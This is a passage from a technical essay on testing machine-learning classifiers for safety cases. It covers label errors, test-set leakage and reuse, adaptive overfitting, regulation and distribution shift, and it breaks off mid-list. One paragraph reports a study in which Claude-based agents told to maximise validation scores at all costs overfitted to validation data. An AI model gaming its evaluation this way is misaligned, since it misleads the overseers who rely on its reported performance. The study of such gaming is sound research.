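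The developer can't reliably correct for wrong labels by subtracting them, because a small mistake in the estimated rate of wrong labels has a large effect on the result. If label errors and classifier errors are independent, the classifier's error rate is e = (d − w)/(1 − 2w), where d is the rate at which the classifier disagrees with the labels and w is the proportion of labels that are wrong. When d is about 1.1 percent, an estimate of 0.8 percent for w gives a classifier error rate of 0.3 percent, but an estimate of 1.2 percent gives minus 0.1 percent, which is impossible.

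Wrong labels are especially dangerous when the classifier and the labeller miss the same objects. For example, a detector might be tested on 10,000 images with an obstacle, 100 of them in thick fog. If it misses 10 obstacles in clear air and 80 in fog, its true miss rate is 0.9 percent. If the labeller overlooks the same 80 obstacles, those images are labelled "track clear" and drop out of the calculation. The measured miss rate is then 10 in 9,920, or about 0.1 percent. Collecting more images labelled this way only moves the bound on the miss rate closer to the wrong value.

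The measured error rate can be too low even if the labeller and the detector miss only some of the same obstacles, which can happen simply because fog makes the task harder for both. If the labeller overlooks 80 percent of the obstacles in fog, regardless of which ones the detector misses, about 26 misses remain and the measured rate is 0.26 percent. A classifier trained on the same labellers' work may share even more of their errors.

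### What audits of labels have found

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3 percent of the labels in each test set were wrong. Correcting these errors did not change how the models ranked, so the errors are less of a concern for choosing between models than for estimating an error rate.

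Recent audits of road images give more worrying results. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used collection for self-driving research. The original labels covered 896 pedestrians. They missed or misplaced between 18 and 49 percent of pedestrians, depending on how small or ambiguous a figure could be and still count. Forty-two pedestrians had no label at all, even though they were at least 40 pixels tall, were clearly recognised by annotators, and were outside the regions that KITTI deliberately leaves unlabelled.

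This audit also gives direct evidence that detectors and human labellers share errors. Under one set of criteria, 330 pedestrian labels were missing or misplaced. The detector YOLOX found at most 186 of these pedestrians, and Cascade R-CNN found at most 260. YOLOX and the original labellers therefore both failed on at least 144. With looser criteria, up to 66 percent of the label errors went undetected.

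*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team then re-annotated four collections. Annotators searched each image several times, and at least eleven people classified each object. Experts then estimated how many objects were still missing. The last column of the table gives missing objects as a share of the original labels, counting only those at least 40 pixels tall that annotators clearly recognised.

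| Collection | Objects missing from original labels | Objects missing after re-annotation | Large, clear objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (roads) | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes (city streets) | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |

The 41.5 percent for KITTI is high partly because it includes objects in regions deliberately left unlabelled. But even the lowest figure in the table, 2.4 percent, is 24 times an error rate of 0.1 percent. Labels of this quality are adequate for comparing detectors that miss a tenth of all objects, but not for showing that a detector misses only one in a thousand.

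The new labels also changed the detectors' scores. Penquitt and colleagues report that rankings remained largely stable, but on KITTI a different detector came first. RT-DETR-L, which they had trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 points in average precision, a measure that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first, now that objects previously counted as its false alarms had labels.

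### Rechecking only the disagreements

Since correcting every label is expensive, testers may want to recheck only those that disagree with the classifier. Suppose that in 10,000 images the classifier is wrong about 100 and the labels are wrong about 100, and that these include 40 images where both give the same wrong answer. The classifier and labels then disagree on 120 images, so the measured error rate is 1.2 percent, slightly above the true rate of 1 percent. A perfect expert reviews the 120 images and finds that the classifier was wrong about 60. The corrected rate of 0.6 percent is too low because the expert did not review the 40 shared errors. In general, perfect rechecking of this kind gives e − s, the true error rate minus the rate of shared errors, which can never exceed the true error rate.

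Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) describes it as the traditional way to handle errors in the reference test against which a new test is compared. According to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, an FDA draft guidance describes it as inadequate on its own for estimating the value of a new test.

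The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well. To show with 95 percent confidence that shared errors affect at most 0.1 percent of agreements, an expert has to recheck 2,995 of them and find no errors. A direct test for an error rate of 0.1 percent needs the same number of error-free instances, so when the target is this low, testers may as well have experts label the whole test set from the start.

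A second, very sensitive detector can help find label errors. In the 2026 audit, reviewing every Grounding DINO report that matched no original label would have found at least 98 percent of the known label errors. However, only 0.4 to 2.1 percent of these reports were real label errors, so a reviewer would have had to check roughly 50 to 250 reports to find each one. The reference labels also still missed some objects, and this method may have missed the same ones.

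### Better labels

Using several labellers works well against lapses of attention. If three people each overlook 10 percent of the obstacles independently, a majority vote misses 2.8 percent, but only 0.1 percent are overlooked by all three. If any labeller marks something, it is therefore better to treat it as a possible obstacle and let others decide than to require a majority from the start.

But if 5 percent of the obstacles are invisible in the image, no number of labellers will find them. The design effect also applies to labellers whose judgements are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates the effective number of N repeated judgements by language models as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between them. By this formula, eleven labellers with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two independent ones.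 The correlation has to be calculated separately for images with and without an obstacle. Otherwise, good labellers seem highly correlated because they all give the right answers.

Penquitt and colleagues found in 2025 that a quick check, asking eleven people "Is this a pedestrian?", introduced more label errors than it removed. Asking separately whether the figure was human and what it was doing, and collecting more answers for doubtful cases, gave much better labels but took about two minutes of annotators' time per figure. Showing annotators a proposed class is another source of error. For kitchen objects in COCO, it raised that class's average share of the answers by 17 percentage points, though it had no such effect in KITTI. Annotators should therefore not see a proposed class.

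When labellers disagree, an adjudicator, usually an expert, can settle ambiguous cases, but will also fail if the image doesn't show the obstacle. The label must then come from another source. In the retinopathy trial, experts graded wider, stereoscopic photographs that the classifier never received. On a railway, a laser scanner or someone walking along the track could provide the label. Testers can also place the obstacles themselves, so they know the correct label without looking at any image.

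Later events can supply labels too. A grey shape in the fog at 400 metres may clearly be a tree at 50 metres, so labellers can use the later frames to label the earlier ones. Salako and Muhammad describe this approach for a monitor that can stop a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, the recorded outcome shows whether that was safe. If it intervenes, a safe stop does not prove that stopping was necessary. Analysts then have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and the label is only as reliable as their simulation.

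## Keeping test data valid over repeated use

A test set with expert labels is expensive, so developers will want to reuse it for the next version of the classifier. Its value as a test then depends on what they have already learned from it. If they trained the classifier on a test image, or on the next frame from the same camera, a correct answer on that image may only show that the classifier has memorised it. Knowing only how earlier versions scored usually has a smaller effect, but one that is harder to notice.

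### Separation and duplicates

Many developers collect one large pool of data and set aside a random part for testing. This makes the test unreliable when instances are related. Suppose each patient in a pool has four X-rays, and 80 percent of the X-rays are randomly assigned to training. Each test X-ray then has a 99 percent chance of having at least one other X-ray from the same patient in the training set. A classifier that recognises the patient's ribs or pacemaker can repeat the diagnosis it learned without finding any sign of the disease. Rajpurkar and colleagues made this mistake in the first version of *CheXNet* (2017), a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They divided 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients by image, but divided them by patient in a later version.

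Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the training process. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields.

The remedy is to put each group of related instances entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The choice of group determines which new cases the result applies to. If no patient appears in both sets, the result applies to new patients at the same hospitals. A claim about new hospitals requires test data from hospitals that contributed nothing to training. For an obstacle detector that will run on only one freight line, testers can use images from that line, provided that the days and obstacles differ from those in the training data. A manufacturer who wants to sell the detector for other lines has to keep entire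 lines out of training. The line is then the independent unit, so a handful of lines gives only a weak bound on the error rate.

Grouping does not catch copies that appear in several groups. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2020) found that 3.3 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10 had a near-duplicate in the training set. The figure was 10 percent for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Comparing checksums finds only identical files. To find cropped or recompressed copies, testers have to compare image content and look at the closest pairs themselves.

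Copies of training images in the test set do little harm if they are spread evenly across conditions. If a classifier makes no errors on 2,995 test images but has memorised 10 percent of them, about 2,695 valid test images remain, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.11 percent. The harm is much greater if the copies include every image of fog, because the test then does not measure performance in fog. When a copy is found, it is better to delete the training image and retrain, because deleting test images changes their mix of conditions.

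Collecting the test data separately, with a different team and different cameras, also protects against links between the training and test data that nobody has thought of. Suppose a crew records all the obstacles for the training pool through a scratched lens. A random split of that pool would put images with the scratch in both the training and test sets, and a detector that had learned to recognise the scratch instead of the obstacles would pass the test.

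### Access, logging and renewal

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes a system that controls who can see which data. Developers have full access to a validation set, which they can use to study errors and compare versions. The system encrypts the test set, and only the people who label it can decrypt it. Labellers and developers must not exchange information outside the system, because its guarantees depend on knowing everything the developers have learned about the test data.

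Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, show what can happen without such a barrier. They had AI agents based on the language model Claude develop machine learning models. They gave some of the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result on the validation data was more than 10 percent better than on data the agents had never seen.

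Ordinary research also often fails to separate the data used to choose settings from the data used to report accuracy. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known programs whose developers used the same images for both. For example, the official ImageNet script for the software library PyTorch checks accuracy on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the most accurate version of the model. Many researchers then report accuracy on those same images because the labels of the official test set are not public.

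A log should record every evaluation, with its date, the exact versions of the classifier and the test set, who asked for it, and what the developers learned from it. Without this record, nobody can tell whether a successful test was the first or the fortieth. In 2015, the organisers of the ImageNet competition found that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit results to the test server at least 200 times in about six months. The rules allowed two submissions a week, and the organisers barred the team for a year.

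Version numbers matter because test sets change too. If a team retrains a classifier and corrects a few test labels between two evaluations, either change could explain a drop from five errors to three. Testers should therefore keep the old version of the test set and rerun every classifier they still want to compare.

A test set should be retired when the developers have used up the planned number of evaluations, or when its images no longer resemble those from the place of use, for example because the trains have new cameras. Retired images are still good training data, but they must never be used for testing again. In ease.ml/meter, the developers receive the old test set after the agreed number of evaluations, and the labellers supply a new one. Adding new images to an old set renews it only partly, because results on the old images are still biased towards classifiers that the developers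 adapted to them.

### Retraining until the bound is met

In Kaindl and Kramer's loop, developers retrain a classifier until its bound is low enough. Suppose they draw 2,995 fresh images for each attempt, stop at the first test without an error, and then claim an error rate below 0.1 percent. A classifier just above that limit passes with a probability of 5 percent. If 14 such classifiers take the test one after another, the probability that at least one passes is

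1 − 0.95^14 = 51 percent.

Even if no test data has leaked and each test is sound, an inadequate classifier can pass if it is retrained and retested enough times. The developer may then present the successful test, in good faith, as evidence at 95 percent confidence. The problem mainly concerns classifiers that are only slightly inadequate, which pass after 20 attempts on average even if retraining never improves them. With a true error rate of 0.2 percent, the chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts is only 3.4 percent.

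To keep the total risk at 5 percent, the developer has to divide δ among the attempts. The developer can plan for 14 attempts and give each an equal share. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, attempt t can get δ/(t(t + 1)). These shares are one half of δ, one sixth, one twelfth and so on, and they never add up to more than δ. The table gives the number of images for an error-free test with a bound of 0.1 percent.

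| Attempt | Equal share of δ, 14 attempts | Images | Shrinking share of δ | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36% | 5,632 | 2.50% | 3,688 |
| 2 | 0.36% | 5,632 | 0.83% | 4,786 |
| 5 | 0.36% | 5,632 | 0.17% | 6,394 |
| 14 | 0.36% | 5,632 | 0.02% | 8,339 |

Shrinking shares suit a developer who expects to pass within three attempts, because they require fewer images in that case. If all 14 attempts are necessary, shrinking shares require about 95,000 images, compared with 79,000 for equal shares. The developer has to choose the scheme before the first attempt, and the authority needs the log to check that no attempt is missing.

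### How results leak into the next classifier

Collecting new test images for every attempt is expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse the old ones. Suppose a detector with a true miss rate of 0.2 percent misses six obstacles in 2,995 images. The developers look at the six, add similar images to the training data and retrain. The new version misses nothing in the old test images, which gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on its miss rate. But its miss rate on other obstacles may still be close to 0.2 percent, because the retraining mainly fixed cases that were already in the test.

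The same thing can happen even if the developers see only scores. A version's high score is partly due to real accuracy and partly due to a chance fit to these particular images. Developers who build the next version on it carry over the chance fit too. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) give the orders of magnitude in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. For k classifiers fixed in advance and n test instances, the measured error rates deviate from the true ones by at most about √(log(k)/n). If each classifier may depend on earlier results, the deviation can reach about √(k/n). For 100 classifiers and 10,000 instances, these limits are roughly 2 and 10 percentage points.

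Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show the effect with artificial data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout instances, each with 10,000 attributes. The attributes and labels were random, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier that took a vote of the 500 most strongly correlated. This classifier was right more than 63 percent of the time on the holdout set.

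The analyst never trained on the holdout set and used it only to confirm each attribute, which many people would consider careful work. By chance, the confirmed attributes have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels. One such correlation is negligible, but 500 combined in one vote are enough to produce the 63 percent.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst submits questions to the algorithm, such as how accurate a particular classifier is, instead of querying the holdout set directly.

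1. It calculates the answer on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference between the two answers with a threshold, for example 4 percentage points, to which it has added some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the answer from the training set. The analyst learns only that the two answers are close.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the answer from the holdout set with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
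5. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. Because no single holdout instance has much influence on the answers, the analyst can hardly adapt a classifier to those particular instances. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50 percent, with an error of up to 4 percentage points due to the threshold.

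The proof allows a very large number of questions as long as few of them exceed the threshold, but its constants are large. To answer 20 questions within 1 percentage point at 95 percent confidence, with a budget of one, the theorem requires about 113 million holdout instances. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and write that the values in the proof are not meant to be applied directly.

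Thresholdout is also poorly suited to measuring rare errors. A threshold of 4 percentage points is forty times an error rate of 0.1 percent. Many neural networks make almost no errors on their training data, so for a network with a true error rate of 5 percent, the gap between training and test error would exceed the threshold on most questions and use up the budget.

### Returning less information

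The system by Hubis and colleagues returns less information and adds no noise. For each new version, it measures the gap between validation and test accuracy. It tells the developers only which of, say, five ranges the gap falls into, such as 0 to 5 percentage points. A large gap suggests that they have adapted the classifier to the validation set and need a new validation set.

The required size of the test set depends on the number of possible signals. A developer who receives one of five signals can respond with at most five different classifiers, and each of those can again lead to five. After 20 rounds, there are about 10¹⁴ classifiers that the developer could have submitted, and the test set has to be large enough to measure the accuracy of all of them. The size given by Hoeffding's inequality grows only with the logarithm of this number, so it remains manageable. The table gives the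 sizes for measuring accuracy within 1 percentage point at 95 percent confidence.

| What the testers evaluate | Instances in total |
|---|---|
| One classifier | 18,444 |
| 20 classifiers fixed in advance, same test set | 33,423 |
| 20 adaptive rounds, same test set, only the worst range so far | about 73,000 |
| 20 adaptive rounds, same test set, one of five ranges each time | about 181,000 |
| 20 adaptive rounds, fresh test set each time | about 668,000 |

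In the third row, the system reports only the worst gap among all versions so far. This signal can change at most four times, so there are far fewer possible histories.

Hubis and colleagues also calculate a saving when two developers share a test set without talking to each other, because the second can ignore the first one's history. Their second developer continues from the first one's latest version, but by their own counting argument, that version already depends on the signals the first developer received. The saving is valid only if the second developer starts from a version that no test result has influenced.

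The counting argument also works with the exact bound for rare errors. Suppose developers learn only whether each classifier passed, and stop at the first pass. They then reach a fifth attempt only after four failures in a row, so their fifth classifier is the same whichever test images caused those failures. The same reasoning applies to every attempt, so all 14 classifiers can be treated as if they had been fixed in advance. Dividing δ by 14 is therefore enough, and developers can use the same 5,632 images for all 14 attempts instead of 79,000 fresh ones.

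This works only if the developers learn neither how many images the classifier got wrong nor which ones. They have to use validation data to find its weaknesses. A test that allows no errors rejects many good classifiers, so a realistic plan would also use a larger test that allows some.

Many developers will want to continue after the first approval and release improved versions. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) considers this for medical algorithms, for which test sets are often small. If the developers learn only whether each modification was approved, all their possible strategies form a tree, and testers can limit the probability of any wrong approval in the whole tree. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, give an explicit division of δ for AI systems that modify themselves. In round t, after p approvals and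 with K candidates per round, each candidate gets

δ / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)].

The first two factors spread δ over the rounds and over the number of approvals. The product C(t − 1, p) · K^p is the number of histories with p approvals, and the remaining K accounts for choosing among the candidates of the current round. Each round's share of δ shrinks quickly, but the required test set grows more slowly. With one candidate per round and three approvals before the 14th round, that round's share is about δ/1,200,000, and an error-free test then needs about 17,000 images to establish a bound of 0.1 percent.

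Sun and colleagues tested the method on a program that classifies forest types. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the method adopted a change only if it was significantly better than the current version. With other methods, up to 20.7 percent of the adopted changes were not real improvements. With theirs, all of them were, and the final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best competing method's. In a safety case, a significant improvement is not enough, because an improved version of a poor classifier may still have an error rate above the limit. The same shares of δ can be used for upper bounds on the error rate instead.

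Developers may be able to make progress without detailed scores. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents only a single bit after each attempt, indicating whether the new version was the best so far. This had little effect on the results across eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. But for a validation set of 5,000 instances and up to 50 attempts, the guaranteed margin was 2.4 percentage points for the first version and 4.7 for the seventh improvement, which is far too wide for rare errors.

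### Why public benchmarks have held up

Researchers have tested classifiers on the same public images for years, often seeing their full scores, and theory suggests that this could have made the images invalid as test data. To check, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet using the original collection procedures, as described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. If adaptation to the old images had caused the drop, newer classifiers should have lost more accuracy than older ones, because their developers had seen more results. Small differences between the old and new images are a better explanation. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs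 and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of severe adaptation.

Several things probably limit overfitting to a reused test set. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that pairs of them were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their errors were independent. Similar classifiers have fewer chances to score well by luck than the same number of dissimilar ones. Blum and Hardt suggested in 2015 that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements over the best result so far, which reveals little about the test set. Bertran and colleagues support a third explanation, that successful methods are simple. In their experiments, a new agent could largely reproduce a model's performance from a description of 32 tokens (short pieces of text), which is too short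 to hold much information about the peculiarities of the validation data.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models and comparing settings chosen on a validation set with settings chosen on the test set. The table shows how much choosing settings on the test set raised the reported accuracy, on average, for each type of model.

| Task | Gain in reported accuracy, percentage points | Same settings chosen either way |
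|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% of runs |
| Artificial digit signals (MNIST-1D) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% of runs |
| Detecting paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% of runs |

They consider the effect mild, because it was usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs and hardly changed the rankings. That comparison is reasonable when choosing between models but misleading in a safety case. Random variation goes in both directions, and a confidence bound can allow for it, whereas choosing on the test set always favours the developer. Their search was also less adaptive than ordinary development, because it drew all 30 settings at random, regardless of earlier results.

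A gain of 0.13 percentage points barely matters for a classifier that gets 5 percent of images wrong, but it can make a safety-critical detector look three times better than it is. Suppose 30 versions all miss 0.2 percent of obstacles, and their errors on the same 2,995 images are independent. The best version will probably have two errors or fewer, an observed rate of at most 0.07 percent. There is a 41 percent chance that it will have at most one error, which would put the upper bound on its error rate below the true rate. Similar versions share many of their errors, which lowers this chance, but developers would have to show in the safety case how similar the versions are.

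The replications are also less reassuring about error rates than about rankings. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure closely, but the classifiers made far more errors on the new images. A safety case depends on the error rate itself, so the cause of the increase hardly matters for this purpose.

Other features of safety tests weaken the protection further. Mania and colleagues cite evidence that a large number of classes makes adaptation harder, but an obstacle detector has only two. Authorities may also want separate results for night, rain and other scenarios. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the test set needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of separate results, until its size reaches the order of √k for k submissions. With a single score, it grows only with the logarithm of k.

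Allouah and Duchi also attacked four collections of tests for language models with up to 32,768 submissions each. In one version, they learned only of new records in the overall score. In the other, they saw the separate task results of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. At the 90th percentile, the difference between the reported score and the score on unseen data averaged 4.1 percentage points in the first version and 8.4 in the second. These attacks were deliberate, and they leave open how often ordinary development does similar harm. Testers can avoid the problem by checking each scenario's bound separately and telling the developers only whether every bound was below its limit.

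### What rules and guidance require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also consider the geographical setting and conditions of use. The Act defines test data as data used for an independent evaluation, but it sets no sample size and no limit on reuse. The documentation must include dated and signed test reports, which would help an authority count test attempts.

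These duties were to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 10 does not apply directly to trains, cars and aircraft, but the European Commission has to take it into account when it writes the rules for those sectors.

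The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more specific about reuse in its 2012 guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology, which discourages repeated use of test data. It advises manufacturers who reuse them anyway to draw the cases at random from a larger database that keeps growing, use each case only a small, fixed number of times, and retire cases from outdated equipment. It also says that the algorithm's developers should have no access to the cases, and that a log should record who used them, under what conditions and with what result. These recommendations cover most of the life of a test set, but they still allow the manufacturer to give developers summary results, which reveal more than whether the algorithm passed. In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also published principles that name patients, sites and methods of data acquisition as possible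 links between training and test data.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants for separate training, validation and test sets that meet stated requirements for quality and independence. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, describes a life cycle for data sets, from requirements and design to verification and maintenance. Both provide a structure for managing test data, but developers still have to work out how many evaluations a particular test set can support.

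The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) restricts access most strictly. In its face recognition tests, developers submit finished software, which NIST runs on images it never releases. Developers therefore cannot train on the test images or look through them for errors, but they can still learn from the scores, because NIST publishes detailed error rates and lets them submit improved versions later. A manufacturer using such a result in a safety case should therefore state how many earlier versions it submitted and divide δ accordingly.

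## When deployment differs from the test

Suppose the manufacturer in the driving example starts selling its car in a rainier region. Rainy-night images now make up 10 percent of the inputs instead of 1 percent, and the shares of the other two situations shrink in proportion. The overall error rate rises from 0.185 percent to about 0.62 percent, even though the same classifier still gets 5 percent of rainy-night images wrong. The old bound therefore no longer applies.

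Known situations can become more or less frequent in deployment than they were in the test. New situations can also appear, such as a new type of vehicle, and the right label for an image can change because the rules change. Which of these has happened determines whether testers can repair the bound on the error rate or need a new experiment.

### Known situations at new frequencies

Testers who have separate results for each situation can reweight them. If u_h is the upper bound for situation h and V_h is its share of the inputs in the new region, the new overall bound is

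Σ V_h · u_h,

provided that all the separate bounds hold together. Take the enriched sample of 7,200 clear-day, 720 rainy-day and 2,080 rainy-night images, with 7, 4 and 104 errors. If each situation gets a third of δ = 0.05, the separate bounds are 0.21, 1.5 and 6.1 percent. The overall bound is 0.39 percent for the old region and 0.91 percent for the new one, and nobody has to label another image. With five errors in the roughly 100 rainy-night images of a simple random sample, the bound for that situation would be 11.9 percent, which alone would add 1.2 percentage points to the overall bound in the new region.

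This repair assumes that the error rate within each situation stays the same. The assumption fails if the test images of rainy nights came from well-lit streets and the new region has mostly unlit country roads. If the classifier gets 10 percent of the new region's rainy-night images wrong, the overall error rate is 1.12 percent, which is above the repaired bound.

If nobody knows the new frequencies, testers can still calculate a worst case. Write p(x) for the probability of input x in the test and v(x) for its probability in deployment, and let e(x) be 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. If no input becomes more than c times as frequent, then

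Σ v(x) · e(x) ≤ c · Σ p(x) · e(x).

A bound of 0.1 percent thus becomes 0.2 percent if c is 2. In the driving example c is 10, which gives a limit of 1.85 percent. This is three times the actual rate because the formula covers the case where all errors occur in the situations that have become more frequent. Testers can also use the highest of the separate bounds, which is 5.9 percent for rain at night at 95 percent confidence, since no mix of known situations can have a higher error rate than the worst of them.

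The value of c is a judgement about the future, so the test data cannot confirm it. Decades of weather records may support a limit on how much rain will increase, but they do not help if a road closure sends all traffic through a tunnel that used to account for one input in 10,000.

### Changed class proportions

The railway obstacle detector has separate bounds on its rates of missed obstacles and false alarms. Both bounds remain valid if obstacles become more or less frequent but look the same as before, but the share of alarms that are correct changes. Suppose the detector misses 10 percent of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of clear images. If 2 percent of images show an obstacle, 65 percent of its alarms are correct, but if only 0.1 percent of images show one, that share falls to 8 percent.

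Engineers can estimate the new proportion of obstacles without labels. Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman, in *Extended Methods to Handle Classification Biases*, describe the method, which statisticians and epidemiologists developed. Let a be the false negative rate, b the false positive rate and r the share of images in which the detector reports an obstacle. The true share is then

π = (r − b)/(1 − a − b).

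If the detector reports an obstacle in 3 percent of images, the estimated share that actually contain one is 2.2 percent. With more than two classes, the same calculation requires inverting a table of error rates. On six public data sets, the corrected class sizes were right on average even when the class proportions differed from those in the test. But they varied considerably, and Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman warn that for small samples the correction can make the result worse. In the obstacle example, a false positive rate of 2 percent instead of 1 percent would halve the estimate to 1.1 percent.

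The method assumes that a and b are the same in deployment as in the test. If snow covers fallen trees in winter and the detector starts to miss half of them, it raises fewer alarms. The formula's estimate of how frequent obstacles are then falls from 2.2 to 1.2 percent, even though the trees are as frequent as before.

### New situations

Reweighting cannot help with a situation that was missing from the test, because there is no error rate to reweight. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, therefore split the probability of failure into two parts:

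P(failure) = P(failure | in scope) · (1 − s) + P(failure | out of scope) · s,

where s is the share of inputs outside the intended scope of use. Testers can bound the in-scope rate by experiment. They cannot take a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues set the out-of-scope rate to 1, which means that the classifier fails every time.

Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. It fails if it misses a sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The target is a failure probability of at most 0.2 percent, at 99.99 percent confidence. If the car never left the scope, testers could accept up to 148 misses in 100,000 images of stop signs. But some drivers will cross into France, and the design of the signs may change. If s is 0.05 percent, the in-scope rate may be at most

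(0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015,

or 0.15 percent. Kläs and colleagues let s grow with time, so a safety case can expire. If the test supports an in-scope rate of 0.1 percent and s grows by 0.05 percentage points a year, the car exceeds its target after two years, even though the classifier has not changed.

The estimate of s is the weak point. It comes partly from fleet data and partly from experts, and Kläs and colleagues ask the experts to be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. It is hard to justify 99.99 percent confidence in a guess about future road signs. If the true share is 0.2 percent instead of 0.05 percent, that share alone uses up the whole target, even if the classifier makes no errors in scope.

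The National Academies committee expects systems in open environments, such as public roads, to meet novel objects even when they stay within the permitted conditions. To keep the formula valid, testers should treat only the conditions that existed at the time of the test as in scope and include later novelties in s. The committee also wants a permanent process for detecting novelties, collecting data on them and retraining the system.

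### When the right label changes

Suppose a country introduces a rule that cars must give way to buses leaving a stop. The right answer for an image of such a bus changes from "proceed" to "give way", although the image is the same. If this affects 0.5 percent of inputs, the error rate can rise from 0.185 percent to as much as 0.685 percent.

Testers can repair the bound by relabelling the stored test images under the new rule and counting the errors again. The frozen classifier's answers stay the same, so the testers don't have to rerun it. This works if the images contain everything the new rule depends on and the mix of inputs stays the same. If doctors redefine a disease by a blood value that nobody recorded with the old scans, testers will need a new experiment. The bus rule may also change the mix, because drivers who now have priority will probably pull out more often.

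### Rejecting doubtful inputs

A classifier that can decline to answer may avoid some of these errors. It usually declines when its confidence score is below a threshold. The system then needs a safe response, which does not have to be an emergency stop. The National Academies committee describes a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car can slow down, approach and look again, and at night it can turn up its headlights.

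The rejector accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. Novel objects are especially difficult because, as the committee explains, a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new object differs from known ones only in other features, the network represents it like a known object and has no basis for rejecting it. A check of whether the car is inside its operational design domain has a similar weakness if it relies on a learned classifier, for example to recognise fog.

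Testers can measure how often a rejector accepts errors on familiar inputs, but its performance on unfamiliar ones is much harder to establish. The committee suggests withholding some known novelties from training and then testing the rejector on them, but concedes that nobody can check before deployment whether they represent future novelties. Kläs and colleagues consider it questionable to use advanced out-of-scope detectors in a quantitative argument at all, though they recommend installing them as a last line of defence. They do allow credit for simple checks with a known effect. If half of the out-of-scope cases in their example occur abroad, and a satellite position check catches 99 percent of those, the permitted in-scope error rate rises from 0.15 to about 0.175 percent. This distinction seems right, because testers know where the border is before the test but can't know which novel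 objects will appear.

An error rate for accepted inputs means little without the rejection rate, because a classifier can lower the first by raising the second. Suppose testers run the driving classifier on 10,000 random images. It rejects 200 and gets 6 of the other 9,800 wrong. They should report both numbers at the same threshold, each with its own upper bound:

- The classifier rejects at most 2.2 percent of inputs.
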